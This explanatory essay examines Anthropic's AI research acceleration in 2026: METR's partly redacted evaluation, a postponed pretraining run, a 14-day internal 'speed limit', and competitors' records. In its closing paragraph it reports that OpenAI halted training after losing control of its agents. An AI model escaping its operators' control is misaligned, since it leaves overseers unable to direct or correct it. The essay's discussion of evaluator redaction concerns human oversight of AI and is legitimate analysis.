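METR's study of the speed-up in Anthropic's AI R&D shows how redaction can limit what evaluators reveal. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained in a statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the study was a separate project begun well before the September commitment. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish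 said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster. A company that wants the industry to slow down could reasonably fear this, but it also has a commercial interest in keeping the same information secret. In September, Amodei had acknowledged that in Anthropic's own reports "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted by Ball). Evaluators were supposed to fix this problem, but part of it remains if Anthropic can redact their evidence.

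The METR findings that did appear are awkward for Amodei because he was asking the industry to slow down while his own company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself and saw no sign of significant bottlenecks. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, saying that, from her reading of the study and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". But most of the period METR measured came before the September essay,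 so the speed-up doesn't show that Amodei ignored his own advice, and it is close to the reason he gave for that advice.

Anthropic's clearest act of restraint was to postpone from November to January the pretraining of its next model, the first and most expensive stage of building it. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if the security and alignment work wasn't good enough by then. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and compliance, and that more than 100 other employees were following them. Amodei acknowledged that smaller research projects, which continued, would recover some of the lost time.

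Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" for companies that are rarely more than a few months apart, but it is modest compared with Anthropic's acceleration. At METR's estimated rate, a year now brings as much progress as 1.9 years used to. If Anthropic made no progress for six weeks of that year, it would still make about 1.7 years' worth in the remaining time.

A Tech Trenches post questions whether outsiders can confirm even this much, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule. But the post also offers some evidence that the delay is real. In the share prospectus it filed on 26 October, Anthropic had already told investors that it was delaying a new base model "for more than a month", and a company can face legal trouble for a false statement in a prospectus. The delay didn't stop Anthropic from selling new models. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first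 pacing essay and two more models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, although by the end of the month it was holding back the general release of some newer models until it could detect misuse better. Anthropic had accepted a longer delay before any of this. Amodei wrote in October that it had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and had probably given up much of a lead of several months.

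Anthropic also adopted a small version of the speed limit. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and the company decides what counts. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time.

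According to METR's study, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, or roughly one every 45 days. If each model depended entirely on the one before, the 14-day wait Amodei has adopted would lengthen that cycle to 59 days, about 30% longer. The 60 to 90 days he wants Congress to impose would lengthen it to between 105 and 135 days, more than double its present length. In practice the effect would be smaller, because people still direct the research and could keep using older models during the wait, but the rule he recommends for everyone would still slow development far more than the one he has adopted alone.

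His rivals' records on slowing down were mixed. OpenAI had halted some of its own training in the summer and again in September, after losing control of its agents. On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Those limits would cap AI's eventual capability but might do little to slow development now. According to Freedom Bunker, Google had released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Hassabis's support for slowing down evidently didn't extend to holding those models back, though it's hard to tell from release dates how fast Google was training the next ones.
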